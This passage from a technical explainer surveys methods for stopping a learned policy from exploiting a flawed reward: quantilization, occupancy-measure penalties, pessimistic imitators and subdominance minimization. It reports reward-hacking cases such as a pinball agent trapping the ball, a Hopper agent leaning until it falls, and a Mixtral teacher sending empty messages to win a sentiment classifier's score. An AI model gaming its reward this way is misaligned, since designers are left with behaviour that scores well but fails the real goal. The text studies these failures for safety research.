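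The margins are small, and Yang and colleagues chose a scale of 1.25 after comparing scales on the same tests. With teachers that had trained for longer, the student led by 0.3 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Students of a much larger teacher did not surpass it. The same four-billion-parameter model scored 45.3% in mathematics at a scale of 1.25, compared with 42.6% when trained by imitation and 59.7% for the teacher.

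The method also extrapolated in a favourable direction. RL had improved the teachers using rewards for correct answers and working programs, so the difference between teacher and student mostly reflected real progress. The difference between a human demonstrator and a noisy clone is a less reliable guide to improvement.

### Choosing from the top of the demonstrated range

A large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh the KL penalty. If the learned reward for circling beside the dock were 10 instead of 2, the policy at $\beta = 1$ would circle 99.5% of the time. *Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, avoids this by using only the order of the rewards. A quantilizer sorts behaviours by learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution. At $q = 1$ it imitates the reference policy, and as $q$ approaches 0 it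 picks the highest-reward behaviour that the reference policy ever produces.

No behaviour becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as before. If $C(y)$ is a cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[C] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,C(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,C(y).$$

*New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that choosing from the top 10% can raise the expected cost at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. These limits hold however wrong the learned reward is, and the designer doesn't need to know what the cost is.

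In the docking example, the top 10% consists of all the circling and all the clean crossings. The quantilizer therefore circles 10% of the time and docks cleanly the other 90%, for an average true reward of 0.8. This is far better than either KL-penalised policy, but only because the cut-off happens to fall just below the clean crossings. With $q = 0.01$, the robot would always circle.

Limiting the increase in risk to tenfold is reassuring only if the original risk was tiny. MIRI notes that quantilization depends strongly on the reference distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. If a robot quantilizes each of ten successive actions with $q = 0.1$, a harmful sequence could become up to $10^{10}$ times as probable. Applying the limit to whole trajectories instead of single actions brings the maximum increase back to tenfold but makes the choice harder to compute. *Quantilal control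 for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, models the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations, the quantilizer's true reward is guaranteed to be at least its proxy reward minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because hidden benefits in some demonstrations may cancel out hidden harms in others, and the top fraction could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

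Carey also tested the method by using a flawed proxy to rank human demonstrations and cloning only the top fraction. In Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a finish line as soon as possible, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and an RL agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the RL agent leaned until it fell. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the RL agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

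Quantilizers earned more true reward than the RL agents in all three tasks, but they outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper, where cloning the top 1% of the 3,835 demonstrations did much better than cloning all of them. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The theory assumes access to the whole reference distribution, but Carey had 380 pinball games, so the top tenth contained 38. Because this kind of quantilizer clones the best demonstrations, it also can't be expected to do much better than they do.

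### Limiting the states a policy visits

A penalty can apply to the situations a policy reaches instead of the actions it takes there. Tien and colleagues tried this on their misidentified rewards. They estimated distribution shift with a classifier, as in their other measurements, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well as the reward.

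Two features of the test may explain this result. Tien and colleagues fixed the classifier before RL began, so it was not updated when the policy produced behaviour that it misclassified. The reward's training data also included completely random behaviour, so a policy could stay close to that data without behaving well.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar penalty with a better reference and a classifier that they kept retraining, and got much better results. They start from a definition. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy's. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\Delta J$ and $\Delta\hat J$ the policy's gains over the reference policy in average true and proxy reward,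 and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. They prove that

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\hat J}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $d_\pi$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ are the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. If the proxy gain exceeds the square root, the true reward must have improved too.

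Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time near the stairs, and a new policy changes that share but divides the rest of its time in the same proportions. Raising the share to 5% gives a $\chi^2$ of 0.16, and raising it to 50% gives 24.3. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would have to rise by 0.24 standard deviations in the first case and almost 3 in the second to guarantee an improvement. KL divergence rises much more slowly, from 0.04 to 1.6, so penalizing it discourages the new policy less strongly from entering states that the reference policy rarely visits.

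Limiting actions alone can fail because small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy looked similar action by action but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

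| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

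When training limited how far the policy's states and actions could move from those of the reference policy, the learned policy outperformed the reference in all four tasks. It achieved most of the improvement possible from training on the true reward in glucose control, and about a ninth of it in the pandemic task. These experiments are the best evidence here that a policy can improve on its reference while staying close to it.

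These results are less directly relevant to learning from rankings. The four tasks used hand-written proxies, and the researchers used the true reward to select the penalty strength. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which a user doesn't know. The theorem is also uninformative about states that the reference policy never visits, since $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that visits them.

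### When the reference is only a model of a person

The reference policy is usually a learned model of the demonstrator, and staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the demonstrator never takes some action but the model gives it a small probability. A policy identical to the model then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

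A good model must give such actions some probability because it can't be certain what the person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can exploit this uncertainty. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and favours simple ones. One explanation is that the person acts as the data show until some new kind of event occurs, and then follows a simple reward-maximising plan. The data can't rule this out if the event has never happened. If describing the event and the plan takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives this explanation at least $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that waits for the event and then follows the plan therefore has a divergence of at most about $20\log 2 \approx 14$, however long the plan continues.

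More demonstrations hardly help, because although they make new events rarer, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. Mixtral generated both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they used RL to train the teacher's side. The reward was a separate classifier's score for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the policy's total divergence to a fixed amount over each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

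With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty messages. After those, the reference model also assigned a high probability to more empty messages, so continuing added almost no divergence. A budget of 10 produced a milder version of the same behaviour. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the trained one 85% of the time at a budget of 10 and 89% at 20.

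A budget of 10 can make a behaviour certain if the reference model produces it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly fail to answer a student who was talking to them. The policy was probably further from real people than from the model of them. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silences, although the average divergence per token was lower. A designer who monitors only that average could therefore miss the change.

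To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put an action at 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. As long as one of the models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Zhu and colleagues apply a similar pessimism to rewards. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could prevent some superhuman performance. For example, a robot following this rule could not start braking early if its driver never did.

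### Beating the demonstrations on every listed cost

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit in 2022, in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*. Instead of keeping the policy near the demonstrations, they try to make it better than each of them on every cost in a list. For cost $f_k$, the *subdominance* of a trajectory $\tau$ relative to a demonstration $\tau_i$ is

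$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha_k\left[f_k(\tau) - f_k(\tau_i)\right] + 1\right).$$

This is zero once the agent beats the demonstration by a margin of $1/\alpha_k$. Training minimises the total over costs and demonstrations.

Suppose the costs are knocks and seconds, with margins of one knock and ten seconds. The person demonstrates one crossing with three knocks in 40 seconds and another with one knock in 60. A crossing with no knocks in 50 seconds has a subdominance of 2, entirely because it is slower than the first demonstration. A crossing with no knocks in 30 seconds has a subdominance of zero. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat by the full margin, so they soon stop affecting training without anyone having to rank them.

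If the true cost is a weighted sum of the listed costs, with no negative weights, then an agent that beats a demonstration on every listed cost also beats it on the true cost. The designer doesn't need to know the weights, which can differ between demonstrators, but must list the costs and say which direction is better for each, much as Syed and Schapire's method required. The list can supply information that a ranking can't. For example, if no demonstration includes a fall downstairs, ranking the demonstrations can't show that falls are bad, but a list that includes falls still penalizes the robot for them. If falls aren't on the list, the robot can fall any number of times without increasing subdominance.

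Shah and colleagues later combined this approach with deep RL and compared the resulting method with T-REX. Even when they gave T-REX features, it had to infer from the ranking which direction was better for each one, whereas their method had this information from the start.
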